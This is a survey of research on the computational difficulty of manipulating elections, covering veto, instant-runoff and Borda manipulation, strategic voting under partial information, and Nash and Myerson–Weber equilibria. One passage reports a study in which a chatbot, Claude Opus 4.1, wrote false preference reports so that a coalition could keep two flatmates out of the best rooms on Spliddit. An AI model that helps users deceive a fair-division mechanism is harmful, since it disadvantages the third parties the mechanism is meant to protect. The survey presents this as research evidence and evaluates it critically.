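*Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) first examines the veto rule, with three candidates and randomly weighted voters who each veto one candidate. Dividing the coalition's vetoes between two rivals is a number partitioning problem, so Walsh used an existing program for that problem and ran 10,000 elections for each setting. The chance that a coalition of size k could elect its candidate closely followed the formula 1 − ⅔e^(−k/√n). This gives one third with no coalition, the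 candidate's ordinary chance of winning, 75% with √n members, and 97% with 3√n members. The program needed almost no search at any size, including the critical one.

Suppose a coalition wants candidate p to win. If both rivals already have at least as many vetoes as p, then p wins whatever the coalition does. If only one rival has fewer vetoes than p, every member should veto that rival. If both have fewer, the members must divide their weight between them, which is difficult only when their total weight barely covers the two gaps. Walsh estimates, by a rough argument, that the probability of such a close call shrinks a little faster than 1/2^k. Trying every division takes about 2^k steps, so the hard cases are too rare to affect the average number of steps much.

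Walsh did find hard elections by constructing them. In these elections, all the voters outside the coalition veto p, and the coalition has exactly twice their weight, so it must split its weight into two equal halves. This is nearly the election from the PARTITION proof in the previous section. The search time rose steeply once the largest weights had about as many binary digits as there were manipulators, for example weights of up to a million for a coalition of twenty. But when he added one voter with a similar weight and a random veto, the problem became easy again.

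Instant runoff was the more serious test, because manipulating it is computationally hard for a single voter with an unweighted ballot. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) improved a search algorithm by Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang. The algorithm simulates the count round by round, using the fact that a ballot counts only for its highest-ranked remaining candidate. When the manipulator's vote is not committed to a remaining candidate, the algorithm works out who would be eliminated without her support, and who would be eliminated if she supported that candidate. If these are different candidates, it explores both possibilities. Walsh's version abandons a branch as soon as the manipulator's preferred candidate is eliminated, and stops at the first successful manipulation.

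In the worst case, the original algorithm's running time grows by 62% with each additional candidate, so 128 candidates multiply it by more than 10²⁶. On an ordinary computer of the time, random elections with 128 voters and 128 candidates took the original nearly two hours on average, while Walsh's version took three minutes. As the number of candidates rose from 64 to 128, and the number of voters rose with it, the number of positions Walsh's version searched grew by about 8% per additional candidate.

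Correlated votes did not make the manipulation problem harder, and almost all of the millions of elections Walsh tested were easy to settle. He drew some of the correlated votes from an urn, returning each ballot with enough copies of itself that the second voter had an even chance of agreeing with the first. He also sampled real rankings from ten teams of scientists choosing among 32 spacecraft trajectories for NASA and from a university hiring committee.

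In many of Walsh's test elections, the program proved that the manipulator had no way to succeed. A lone voter had a good chance of success only when there were few voters and few candidates, and the slowest searches came from elections where she had almost no chance. When Walsh let a coalition cast identical ballots, it could elect a randomly chosen candidate about half the time once it had √n members. The experiments used small electorates, so they confirm this threshold only at the scale of committees.

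### Heuristics and solvers for the Borda count

Manipulating a Borda election is NP-hard for two manipulators, but Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that a simple method called Reverse never needs more than one manipulator beyond the minimum. Each manipulator in turn ranks the preferred candidate first and the others in reverse order of their current scores.

In *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), who also gave one of the two hardness proofs, looked for methods that would avoid the extra manipulator Reverse can need. Suppose a has 3 points, b has 4, c has 5 and the manipulators' candidate p has none, with ties going to p. Reverse starts with the ballot p>a>b>c, which brings each rival to 5 points. The second ballot must then raise one rival to 7 points, while p reaches only 6, so Reverse needs a third manipulator.

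Two manipulators are enough if they plan their ballots together. They give p 6 points, so a can gain 3 more points, b 2 and c 1 without overtaking p. They must divide two 2s, two 1s and two 0s among these rivals. Davies and colleagues' Largest Fit method gives the largest remaining score to the rival with the most room, so a gets 2 and 1, b gets 2 and 0, and c gets 1 and 0. The ballots p>b>a>c and p>a>c>b produce these totals, and p wins a four-way tie on 6 points.

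Largest Fit assigns scores without tracking which manipulator awards each one. Davies and colleagues proved that the scores can always be rearranged into valid ballots with the same totals if every score appears once per manipulator and every rival receives one score per manipulator. Their second method, Average Fit, divides each rival's room by the number of scores that rival has yet to receive. It then gives the rival with the highest average the largest score that still fits.

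The table gives the share of test elections in which each of the three methods used the fewest possible manipulators. The elections were random, with up to 128 voters and 128 candidates.

| Method | Independent random votes | Correlated votes from an urn |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 75% | 76% |
| Largest Fit | 83% | 42% |
| Average Fit | 99% | over 99% |

Largest Fit does badly when many voters agree, and the number of extra manipulators it needs in the worst case has no fixed limit. But a manipulator can run all the methods and keep the best answer. *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2010) notes that if another method needs one manipulator fewer than Reverse, its answer must be optimal, because Reverse is guaranteed to need at most one more than the minimum. Voters can also manipulate Borda without this theory, and the paper mentions that observers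 identified strategic voting in Kiribati in 1991, when the country used a variant of Borda to choose its presidential candidates.

Davies and colleagues used a constraint solver to find the true minimum. A constraint solver is a general-purpose program that takes variables and conditions and searches for values that meet all the conditions. The Borda problem is easy to put in this form. With t manipulators, let x(j, s) be the number of manipulators who give s points to rival j. The conditions are that the manipulators give out each score t times, that each rival receives t scores, and that no rival's points exceed its room. By the rearrangement theorem, any whole-number solution can be turned into a set of real ballots.

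An integer programming solver can work from the same conditions. It first allows the counts to be fractions, which makes the problem easy even in the worst case. If this easier problem has no solution, t manipulators cannot succeed. If it has a solution where a count is, say, 2.4, the solver splits the problem into one version where that count is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3, and repeats the process on each. This can take exponential time, but finding that one version has no solution even with fractions often eliminates a large part of the search.

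With a limit of one hour per election, the constraint solver found the exact minimum for 32,502 of 32,679 elections with independent votes and for all but one of 31,530 with correlated votes. NP-hardness therefore prevented an exact answer within the limit in about one election in 360 across both groups.

### Language models as strategic advisers

These programs are short. Walsh's instant-runoff algorithm takes 20 lines of pseudocode, and Reverse takes seven. A language model that can write and run code would have to invent little, and a user could ask it for help without knowing that the literature exists. An experiment with nearly 100,000 neural networks showed that they can also learn to manipulate from practice.

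*When AI Democratizes Exploitation* (Verma and Unnikrishnan, 2025) examines what happens when a user simply asks a chatbot for a strategy, though in fair division rather than voting. Spliddit, a free website, divides rent among flatmates. Each person states how much each room is worth to them, and the site assigns rooms and rents so that nobody would prefer someone else's room at its price. The site's creators knew that people could gain by stating false values, but assumed that few users would understand the algorithm well enough to do this. Such obscurity is a weaker defence than computational hardness.

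Verma and Unnikrishnan told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 that five people were sharing a rent of $36. The user was person A, who could work with B and C, knew little about the algorithm, and wanted to keep D and E out of the three best rooms. In response to this single request, the model explained the algorithm and supplied false values for A, B and C. The plan kept D and E out of those rooms in the site's demonstration version.

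The table shows whether anyone profited from the plan by comparing its outcome with the honest outcome. A person's surplus is their honest value for the room minus the rent, calculated here from the published figures.

| Person | Honest reports | Surplus | With the plan | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Room 5, $4.20 | $0.80 | Room 1, $9.20 | $0.80 |
| B | Room 4, $5.20 | $0.80 | Room 2, $9.20 | −$0.20 |
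| C | Room 2, $9.20 | $0.80 | Room 3, $9.20 | −$1.20 |
| D | Room 1, $9.20 | $0.80 | Room 4, $5.20 | $0.80 |
| E | Room 3, $8.20 | $0.80 | Room 5, $3.20 | $0.80 |

Measured by each person's honest values, the supposed victims lose nothing, A gains nothing, and B and C end up worse off. In another scenario, D and E understate their preferences to save money. Their rents fall to $7 each, but they get the two worst rooms, and their surpluses drop to −$1 and −$3. E does benefit in a scenario where four people secretly subsidise E, getting the best room for $7.

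The study is good evidence that a chatbot will turn a layperson's goal into specific false reports, but not that those reports serve the user's interests. It used only four hand-picked scenarios, so it gives no success rate. For voting, asking a model for a strategic ballot is probably less reliable than having it run one of the programs above, which check every answer by counting the votes.

### Voting rules trained against manipulators

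AI can also help defend elections against manipulation. In *Learning Resilient Elections with Adversarial GNNs*, Li, Shah and Giusti (2026) train a voting rule to choose good winners even when some voters manipulate, rather than trying to make manipulation difficult.

Their rule is a graph neural network, which processes points and the links between them. Each voter and each candidate is a point, and each link carries the voter's score for the candidate. The network outputs every candidate's probability of winning. By design, it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. It is trained for high social welfare, measured in different runs by the sum, the product or the minimum of the voters' utilities. A second network converts true utilities into strategic ballots and is trained to raise each voter's own expected utility. On average, 20% of the voters use these ballots, and the rest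 vote sincerely. The two networks train side by side, so the rule adapts as the manipulators improve.

Li and colleagues then froze the trained rule and trained new manipulators against it. When manipulators knew only their own preferences, the rule was resilient, and welfare stayed higher than under a rule trained only on sincere votes. When they knew everyone's preferences, it was resilient in six of nine combinations of dataset and welfare measure. When they knew who would win if everyone voted sincerely, the frozen rule remained partly exploitable, and welfare stayed stable only if the rule kept training.

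The first result may be partly due to a weak opponent, since the manipulating network in that setting had only 13,729 parameters. The last result is more worrying, because opinion polls give voters roughly that kind of information. An authority could retrain the rule after each election, as Li and colleagues suggest, but voters might reasonably object to a rule that changes each time and nobody can check by hand.

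### Whether hardness can be built in

Defenders of the computational approach can reply that the attacks above target old rules, and that a rule designed to resist manipulation might withstand them. Faliszewski and Procaccia describe several attempts to design such rules. Conitzer and Sandholm added a preliminary round of head-to-head contests to eliminate some candidates before the main rule applies. Edith Elkind and Helger Lipmaa combined different rules in a way that resembles instant runoff. They also modified rules with one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and are used in much of cryptography.

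Isaksson and colleagues object that constructions of this kind offer worst-case hardness, which proved inadequate for instant runoff and Borda. The comparison with cryptography also offers limited encouragement, because a cipher's designer can have keys drawn at random from a set chosen so that nearly every case is hard, while a voting rule's designer has no control over how people vote. With few candidates, a single manipulator who knows the other ballots can still try every ranking, whatever the rule.

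A rule that is hard to manipulate on average would therefore need many candidates and would have to fall outside the quantitative theorems. This is impossible for uniformly random votes, because Mossel and Rácz's theorem covers every rule that is not close to a strategy-proof one, and strategy-proof rules don't need hardness. Manipulation might still be hard on average in other kinds of electorate. Friedgut and colleagues observe that no theorem could cover all of them, since for any rule one can imagine an electorate that produces only profiles nobody can manipulate. Faliszewski and Procaccia accordingly treated the question as open in 2010. But someone would have to show that manipulation is hard in real electorates, and the correlated and real votes that Walsh tried were as easy to manipulate as the random ones.

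A proof that P differs from NP would make little difference here, since Walsh's program would still take three minutes. Nearly all of these programs need the other voters' ballots as input, which is a more practical obstacle for the manipulator.

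## What a manipulator must know about the other voters

Real voters rarely have the other voters' ballots, which Walsh's programs need, so a manipulator has to guess how the others will vote. Her guess is useful only if it indicates whether one ballot might change the result and which false ballot would change it in her favor.

### How often one vote decides an election

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B, and a voter faces n others, where n is even. She is pivotal, meaning that her ballot changes the winner, if the others split exactly in half. If each of them votes for A with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance of an exact split is

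C(n, n/2) × p^(n/2) × (1 − p)^(n/2),

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose which half votes for A. For large n, Stirling's formula, n! ≈ √(2πn) × (n/e)^n, gives C(n, n/2) ≈ 2^n × √(2/(πn)). Her chance of being pivotal is therefore about

√(2/(πn)) × (4p(1 − p))^(n/2).

The second factor is 1 if p is exactly one half. For any other p it shrinks exponentially as n grows.

| Other voters | p = 0.5 | p = 0.51 |
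|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.0% | 7.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% (1 in 1,250) | about 1 in 10⁹⁰ |

With p = 0.51, 4p(1 − p) is 0.9996. Its 50th power is 0.98, but its 500,000th power is about 10⁻⁸⁷. In *To vote or not to vote*, Owen and Grofman (1984) derive nearly the same formula and show that the exponent depends on the square of the gap between p and one half. With 1,000 voters and p = 0.6, the chance that one vote decides the outcome is on the order of 10⁻¹¹.

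The figure of 10⁻⁹⁰ assumes that the voter knows p exactly, and no voter does. Independent coin flips would also produce much narrower margins than real elections do. *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power* (Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx, 2002) points out that a million evenly split voters would typically produce a margin of about a tenth of a percentage point.

A more realistic voter has a forecast with a margin of error. Suppose it puts A's share anywhere between 45% and 55%, with all totals equally likely. A million voters can produce about 100,000 different totals in that range, and one of them is a tie, so her chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 100,000. With n voters, the chance is now proportional to 1/n. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) found roughly this pattern in American and European elections. *A new argument for estimating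 the probability* (Gelman, 2024) presents a related proof by the philosopher Toby Ord that, if the forecast has a single peak, the chance cannot be much below 1/n unless the result is almost certain.

Under the same forecast, a coalition of 1,000 voters (√n for this electorate) would decide the result only about 1% of the time, far less often than expected from the √n threshold.

With three or more candidates, a lone voter can change the result only if the race is tied or nearly tied. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, proved that with n voters and uniformly random rankings, the chance of a tie is of order 1/√n under plurality, Borda, instant runoff and minimax, if a tie is possible. Under other assumptions about voters, the chance can be exponentially small. In a collection of real rankings, Xia found ties in 1.6% of elections under Borda and 31.3% under veto. The veto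 figure is high because some of the elections had more candidates than voters.

A lone manipulator is therefore most likely to succeed in a committee. In a large electorate, she will usually learn from information about the other voters that her ballot makes no difference.

### Ballots that can help but cannot hurt

A voter who does not know the other ballots may still find a false ballot that carries no risk. *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information* (Conitzer, Walsh and Xia, 2011) represents her knowledge as the set of profiles she cannot rule out. A false ballot is a dominating manipulation if it gives her at least as good a result as her sincere ballot in every profile in the set and a better result in at least one.

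If the manipulator knows how everyone else will vote, the set contains only one profile. This is ordinary manipulation, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. If she knows nothing, the set contains every profile, and Conitzer and colleagues proved that Borda then allows no dominating manipulation. This is because every false ballot reverses her true ranking of some pair of candidates, and the other voters might be evenly divided between those two, in which case the false ballot could elect the one she likes less.

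They stated the same result for every rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Reijngoud and Endriss (2012), in *Voter Response to Iterated Poll Information*, found an exception when the number of voters is even. Suppose four voters use a rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the candidate whom voter 1 ranks last. If voter 1's true ranking is A>B>C, she should submit A>C>B even if she knows nothing about the others' votes, because the fallback is then B instead of C. This rule is contrived, and minimax does not have the same defect.

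Reijngoud and Endriss mainly studied what voters can learn from opinion polls. In their model, everyone answers the poll sincerely and the organiser publishes some summary of the answers. One voter then looks for a dominating manipulation, assuming that nobody else will change their ballot. The table gives some of their results for n voters and m ≥ 3 candidates.

| What the poll reveals | Can a voter have a dominating manipulation? |
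|---|---|
| Nothing | No under minimax if n ≥ 3, or under plurality, Borda and veto if n ≥ 2m − 2 |
| The winner | Yes under plurality and Borda if n ≥ 4; no under veto if n ≥ 2m − 2 |
| Who beats whom head to head | Yes under minimax if n is even; no under plurality if n ≥ 10 |
| Enough to work out the winner for any ballot she might cast | Yes under every rule that the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers |

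Under plurality, a manipulator may need to know only who is winning. Suppose a voter prefers C to A and A to B. She names C in a poll, and the organiser announces that B is ahead. C is losing even with her support, so she loses nothing by switching to A, who may be one vote behind. This reasoning works because the poll includes her own answer. If she knew only that B would win without her vote, switching would be risky, because her vote might be all C needs to win.

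Conitzer and colleagues proved that finding a dominating manipulation with partial information is NP-hard under Borda and minimax, even if the manipulator knows everything about each other voter's ranking except the order of at most four pairs of candidates. The problem remains easy under plurality and veto. They consider limited information a promising defence.

These proofs again concern the worst case with many candidates. In the Borda proof, the hard part is deciding whether the rankings can be completed in any way that lets the false ballot make a difference. A manipulator who simulates likely completions and accepts small risks does not need to decide that.

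### When like-minded voters have the same idea

A voter who correctly predicts how everyone with different preferences will vote can still get a worse result by manipulating, because voters who share her preferences may cast the same false ballot. Suppose four voters use the Borda count, with ties going to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. Two of them rank A>B>C, one ranks B>C>A and one ranks C>B>A. Sincere ballots give B 5 points, A 4 and C 3. If one of the first two voters submits A>C>B, all three candidates have 4 points and A wins the tie. If both do so, their least preferred candidate, C, wins with 5 points.

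When too many like-minded voters cast the same strategic vote, the result can be worse for them than if they had all voted sincerely. Slinko and White (2013), in *Is it ever safe to vote strategically?*, call this overshooting. They call a strategic vote safe if it cannot leave the voter worse off than sincere voting would, however many like-minded voters cast it too, as long as everyone else votes sincerely.

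In a larger example with 94 voters, sincere Borda ballots give B 99 points, A 96 and C 87. Seventeen voters rank A>B>C, and each of them who submits A>C>B takes a point from B and gives it to C. If between four and eight do this, A wins. If ten or more do, C wins. Too few false ballots can also backfire. In an example with 41 voters and five candidates, a false ballot elects a worse candidate than sincere voting if two to six like-minded voters cast it, and a better one if eight or more do.

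Slinko and White proved that every non-dictatorial rule with three or more possible winners has some profile where a voter can manipulate safely. A safe manipulation may still not change the winner. In Florida in 2000, a Nader supporter who preferred Gore to Bush could safely vote for Gore, because extra votes for Gore could never help Bush. Too few did so, and Bush won the state by 537 votes, while 97,488 people voted for Nader.

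Software could make these mistakes more or less common. In the four-voter example, if both supporters of A used a program that treated each of them as the only manipulator, both would cast the false ballot and C would win. A program that coordinated its users could assign the false ballot to just one of them or, in the 94-voter example, to six of the seventeen.

### Networks that learn to manipulate with limited information

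Dominance is a strict standard. A ballot that helps in 999 profiles and hurts in one does not meet it, even though most manipulators would want to cast that ballot. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2025), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, instead measured how much a voter can gain on average. They trained over 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes, each to cast one voter's ballot while everyone else voted sincerely, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

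The network's input is the voter's utility for each candidate and one of six kinds of information about the election.

| Information | What the network receives |
|---|---|
| Plurality scores | Each candidate's number of first places |
| Plurality ranking | The order of the candidates by first places |
| Majority matrix | Who beats whom head to head |
| Margin matrix | Who beats whom, and by how many votes |
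| Qualitative margin matrix | Who beats whom, and the order of the victories by size |
| Sincere winners | Who wins if everyone votes sincerely |

The network assigns a probability to every possible ranking (720 with six candidates), and the most probable ranking becomes the ballot. The researchers trained it on sample elections for which they had already worked out the best ballots.

The profitability of a ballot is

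(expected utility with this ballot − expected utility with the sincere ballot) ÷ (utility of the best candidate − utility of the worst).

Suppose a voter's utilities are 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.1 for C. If a false ballot makes B win instead of C, its profitability is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Profitability is zero if the ballot changes nothing and negative if it backfires. Holliday and colleagues averaged profitability over thousands of new elections and compared the average with that of an ideal manipulator who knows every ballot.

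They tested plurality, Borda, instant runoff, minimax and four other rules that elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. Black's rule elects the Borda winner when there is no Condorcet winner. Nanson's rule repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores. Split Cycle deletes the narrowest victory in every majority cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. Stable Voting refines Split Cycle and usually leaves fewer ties.

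The researchers generated elections in three ways. One used independent random utilities, and another drew rankings from the Mallows model, which scatters them around a common ranking. In both, large enough networks learned to gain from manipulating under all eight rules using only the majority matrix. This includes plurality, although Reijngoud and Endriss proved that with ten or more voters the same information never allows a dominating manipulation under that rule. The networks could still gain because they could accept some losses in return for larger gains, which a dominating manipulation rules out.

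The majority matrix is probably sufficient because it shows who the serious contenders are. A candidate who beats most of the others head to head tends to do well under any of these rules, so the voter can tell which rival to rank lower and which acceptable candidate to rank higher. Knowing the exact margins made a big difference only under Borda and Black's rule. A candidate's Borda score is n(m − 1)/2 plus half the sum of that candidate's margins, so a voter with the margin matrix can calculate the Borda result of any ballot she might cast.

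Plurality scores were much less useful. With six candidates, they allowed profitable manipulation only under plurality and, perhaps barely, Borda. The scores count only first places, and with ten voters many candidates will have similar totals.

Borda was highly manipulable, and smaller networks could learn to exploit it than were needed for, for example, Stable Voting. Each place on a Borda ballot is worth one point more than the place below it, so with six candidates a voter can take four points from her favourite's main rival by moving that rival from second place to last. Instant runoff was harder for the networks to manipulate, even though an ideal manipulator gains more under it than under some of the other rules. This is probably because the best ballot depends on the order of eliminations, and therefore on first-place counts in later rounds, which neither the majority matrix nor the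 plurality scores show. Networks that knew only the sincere winners still achieved 30–40% of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff, but almost nothing or a loss under minimax and Split Cycle.

Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable rules overall. In the third kind of election, where voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks could not profit from manipulating minimax, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule. Stable Voting was barely manipulable with eleven voters but more so with ten, because an even number of voters can produce tied head-to-head contests.

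Holliday and colleagues let only one voter manipulate, and they do not know what would happen if everyone did, or whether the manipulations harm the group. They add that other network designs might do better, and that their method cannot go beyond six candidates because the network needs a separate output for every ranking. The networks fell further behind the ideal manipulator as the number of candidates rose from three to six, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the difficulty of the task and how much to the networks' small size. A voting rule that resisted these networks might not resist a program that simulates thousands of elections consistent with the available information.

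### People and multi-winner elections

People also try to manipulate Borda elections, and in 2009 the economists Sebastian Kube and Clemens Puppe published experiments on when and how they do so. In large elections, people respond to polls even though a single ballot is unlikely to matter. Owen and Grofman describe how John Anderson, a third candidate in the 1980 United States presidential election, lost support as pollsters and commentators told his supporters they would waste their votes. Owen and Grofman call this reasoning absurd, since one vote for Jimmy Carter or Ronald Reagan would not have changed the result either. The reasoning is easier to defend if a voter sees herself as joining a large group of like-minded voters, and Slinko and White define an incentive to vote strategically in this way.

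Information also mattered when every voter was a learning program. In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) simulated elections in which up to 40 voters use approval ballots to choose a committee from up to 20 candidates. The voting rules are designed to represent as many voters as possible, so a ballot loses weight once a candidate it approves has won a seat. If the others will elect your favourite anyway, you can leave her off your ballot and keep its full weight for your second choice. The simulated voters learned to do this when they knew everyone's preferences.

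When voters knew only their own preferences and the overall distribution, they settled on approving their top few candidates. This is a sincere ballot in the sense that it never skips a candidate in favour of a worse one. The comparison with the full-information elections is not quite fair, because the researchers constructed those elections so that voters would gain by lying. With these sincere ballots, voters also approved too few candidates for the good of the group. Requiring each voter to approve a number of candidates equal to at least 40% of the number of seats, rounded down, raised total welfare in about half of 576 test settings and lowered it in 3%.

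### Predicting ballots with AI

AI could supply some of the information that manipulators lack. A program could combine polls, extrapolate from committee members' past votes, or use a language model to simulate the electorate.

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026), in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, tested the simplest version of the last idea by comparing language models' predictions with five polls. Nine model configurations had made the predictions almost daily during the 2024 United States presidential campaign, in response to a prompt asking what percentage of voters would have a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. All nine overestimated Harris's favourability, by 10–40%. The median prediction was about 60%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted more than 80%. The errors for Trump were 5–10%, in no consistent direction. Models with web access were no more accurate.

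These models date from 2024, and the researchers asked a plain question without trying to make the answers more accurate. The study is therefore weak evidence about what a current system could do with polling data and a carefully designed method. It also measured national opinion of the candidates, whereas a committee manipulator needs to predict individual ballots.

In a committee, a manipulator who mispredicts only a few votes can get a worse result than a sincere ballot would have given her. In the seven-voter plurality election described earlier, the lone supporter of C votes for B because she expects the other six to split evenly between A and B. If one supporter of A and one supporter of B vote for C instead, she has mispredicted two of the six votes. B wins, but C, her favourite, would have won if she had voted sincerely.

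In large electorates, better forecasts would help few individual voters. Suppose AI narrows the earlier forecast for a million voters from 45–55% to 49–51%. The chance of being pivotal rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20,000. If the new forecast is instead 52–54%, the chance becomes negligible. Accurate prediction is more valuable to a coordinated group, which can use it to choose elections it can swing and to avoid overshooting.

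### Secret ballots and withheld tallies

The obvious defence is to limit what manipulators can learn about the other voters. A secret ballot hides how each person voted, but polls and partial counts can still reveal who the contenders are. Many countries therefore restrict polls too. Mavridis and Ortuño-Ortín (2018) cite a survey of 83 countries, 38 of which had a blackout period for pre-election polls. In Italy it lasts 15 days.

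Blackouts also make it harder for voters to avoid splitting their votes among similar candidates. Reijngoud and Endriss simulated elections with 50 voters and five candidates, in which voters responded to a series of polls by putting their favorite of the two front-runners at the top of their ballots. Plurality and instant runoff then elected the Condorcet winner significantly more often than without polls, while Borda showed no significant change.

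A ban on publishing polls does not stop a well-funded campaign from commissioning its own or building a prediction model. The ban may therefore widen the gap between informed and uninformed voters, which even defenders of strategic voting regard as a problem. It will also offer less protection as AI gets better at predicting votes from other data.

Publishing full rankings after an election lets outsiders check the count, but in a committee that votes every month it also gives a manipulator good training data for predicting the next vote. An organiser can compromise by publishing only the information that is least useful to a manipulator under the voting rule in use. For a Borda election with six candidates, the experiments by Holliday and colleagues suggest that a preliminary poll could report first places fairly safely but should leave out the head-to-head results. Under plurality, however,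 first-place totals are what a manipulator needs.

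## Elections in which every voter is strategic

The manipulators discussed so far could treat the other ballots as fixed. A manipulator can't do this when the other voters are also strategic, because each voter's best ballot then depends on how the others vote. Game theorists usually analyse such an election by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of ballots in which no voter can gain by changing only their own.

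No human electorate is fully strategic. Bouton and Ogden (2017), in *Group-based Voting in Multicandidate Elections*, cite studies in which 3–17% of voters chose someone other than their favourite. They also cite estimates that 40–85% of voters are strategic, including many who have no reason to vote for anyone but their favourite. An electorate of AI agents could come much closer to 100%.

### Why Nash equilibrium predicts so little

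Suppose all the voters in the seven-voter plurality election described earlier vote for C. If one switches, C still wins six to one, so nobody gains by switching. This is a Nash equilibrium even though only one voter likes C best, and it would still be one if all seven ranked C last. Elkind, Markakis and colleagues note in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting* (2014) that with three or more voters, every candidate wins in some equilibrium, whatever the voters' preferences. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) calls Nash equilibrium "effectively useless" here. Knowing everyone's ranking does not help, because a voter still cannot change the result alone.

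### A slight preference for honesty or for staying at home

In these equilibria most voters cannot change the result by changing their own ballot, so they are indifferent about how they vote. Theorists therefore add a small motive that applies only in this case. Truth-biased voters then vote for their favourite, and lazy voters abstain. With either motive, a candidate whom everybody ranks last cannot win in equilibrium.

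Whether voters are truth-biased or lazy can decide the winner. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, one voter ranks B>C>A and three rank C>B>A. Ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet, and A wins if nobody votes. Truth-biased voters all vote sincerely, and C wins by three to one. With lazy voters, the only equilibrium is for B's supporter to vote alone, and B wins. A single vote for C would only produce a tie, which B wins, so no supporter of C gains by turning out alone. If two of them voted, C would win, but B's supporter would then stay at home. One of the two would no longer be needed and would stay at home as well, and B's supporter could then return and win the tie.

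Truth-biased voters usually have a stable outcome in a large electorate, because sincere ballots form an equilibrium whenever the leader is at least two votes ahead. Lazy voters seldom have a stable outcome. In *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, Desmedt and Elkind (2010) found that under random tie-breaking, unless all lazy voters have the same favourite, an equilibrium requires them to split into equal groups, each supporting one of the tied candidates. Such a split is impossible when the number of voters is prime and larger than the number of candidates.

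Some bad equilibria remain even when voters have both motives. Suppose four voters all like A best, but two rank B second and the other two rank C second. If the first two vote for B and the others vote for C, the tie is broken at random. If one voter switches to A, the other pair's candidate wins, so nobody gains by switching alone, even though all four would prefer A.

### When groups can change their votes together

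Those four voters would escape easily if they could talk to each other. A strong equilibrium is a set of ballots in which no group of voters can all gain by changing their ballots together. Under plurality with an odd number of voters, a candidate can win in a strong equilibrium exactly when that candidate is the Condorcet winner.

A candidate can win a plurality election in a strong equilibrium if and only if it is the Condorcet winner. If X wins but a majority prefers Y, that majority can elect Y by voting for Y together, so X's victory is not a strong equilibrium. If X is the Condorcet winner and everybody votes for X, the voters who prefer any particular rival are a minority and cannot elect that rival. *Strong equilibrium outcomes of voting games are the generalized Condorcet winners* (Sertel and Sanver, 2004) proves the same result for several other rules, including instant runoff and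 plurality with a runoff.

In the seven-voter election, B therefore wins in every strong equilibrium, whereas sincere voting elects A. But if there is no Condorcet winner, there is no strong equilibrium. For example, if three voters have the rankings A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, two of them can always replace the winner with a candidate they both prefer.

### Beliefs about who can win

Voters in a large electorate cannot all negotiate, but they can read the same polls. In *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, Myerson and Weber (1993) built a model around the beliefs that voters form from these polls.

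Voters start with a shared belief about which pairs of candidates might tie for first place. Let p(i, j) be the probability that one more vote decides between candidates i and j, and let u(i) be the voter's utility if i wins. Three-way ties are rare enough to ignore. The expected gain from giving candidate i a vote is then

G(i) = Σ p(i, j) × (u(i) − u(j)),

summed over all the rivals j. Under plurality, a voter chooses the candidate with the highest G.

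The belief must also be consistent with the resulting ballots. If candidate i's expected score is lower than candidate j's, voters must believe that a tie between i and any third candidate is much less likely than a tie between j and that third candidate. A voting equilibrium is a set of beliefs and ballots that meets both requirements, and Myerson and Weber proved that one always exists.

Take a large electorate with a divided majority.

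| Share of voters | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 32% | A > B > C |
| 28% | B > A > C |
| 20% | C > A > B |
| 20% | C > B > A |

If all voters vote sincerely under plurality, C wins with 40% of the vote, although 60% of voters rank C last. A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 52 to 48 and C by 60 to 40.

Now suppose everyone believes that a tie between B and C is a hundred times as likely as either of the other two ties. One voter has utilities of 1 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C. If the probability of each unlikely tie is one unit, G(A) is 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and G(B) is −0.4 + 60 = 59.6. She votes for B, as do the other supporters of A with similar utilities. B gets 60%, C gets 40% and A gets nothing, which confirms the belief that A had little chance of winning.

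The same reasoning works for any pair.

| Pair that voters expect to be in contention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| B and C | 0% | 60% | 40% |
| A and B | 52% | 48% | 0% |

None of these results is close, but voters' choices depend only on the relative probabilities of the ties. The political scientist Maurice Duverger observed that plurality elections favour two-party systems, a tendency known as Duverger's law. Voters in the model desert any candidate they expect others to desert, which is one explanation for the law. The model does not predict which two candidates will survive, and B can win even though 52% prefer A.

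C can also win in equilibrium. If voters expect A and B to have equal support, neither looks like the stronger challenger to C, so the majority stays divided. Bouton and Ogden note that theorists often regard this outcome as unstable, because a small lead for A or B would attract the other's supporters. *One Person Many Votes* (2008) warns that when there are many equilibria, someone can influence the result by drawing attention to a particular candidate.

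Myatt (2007), in *Theory of Strategic Voting*, objects that complete desertion depends on voters having common knowledge of the electorate. In his model, voters are uncertain about each other's support and coordinate only partly. Bouton and Ogden reply that the two-candidate equilibria, in which desertion is complete, also exist in Myatt's model, and that he acknowledges them but concentrates on the others.

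### Approval voting and the Condorcet winner

Under approval voting, a voter should approve every candidate whose G is positive. The voter in the last example would approve both A and B, so she can help B against C while still supporting A.

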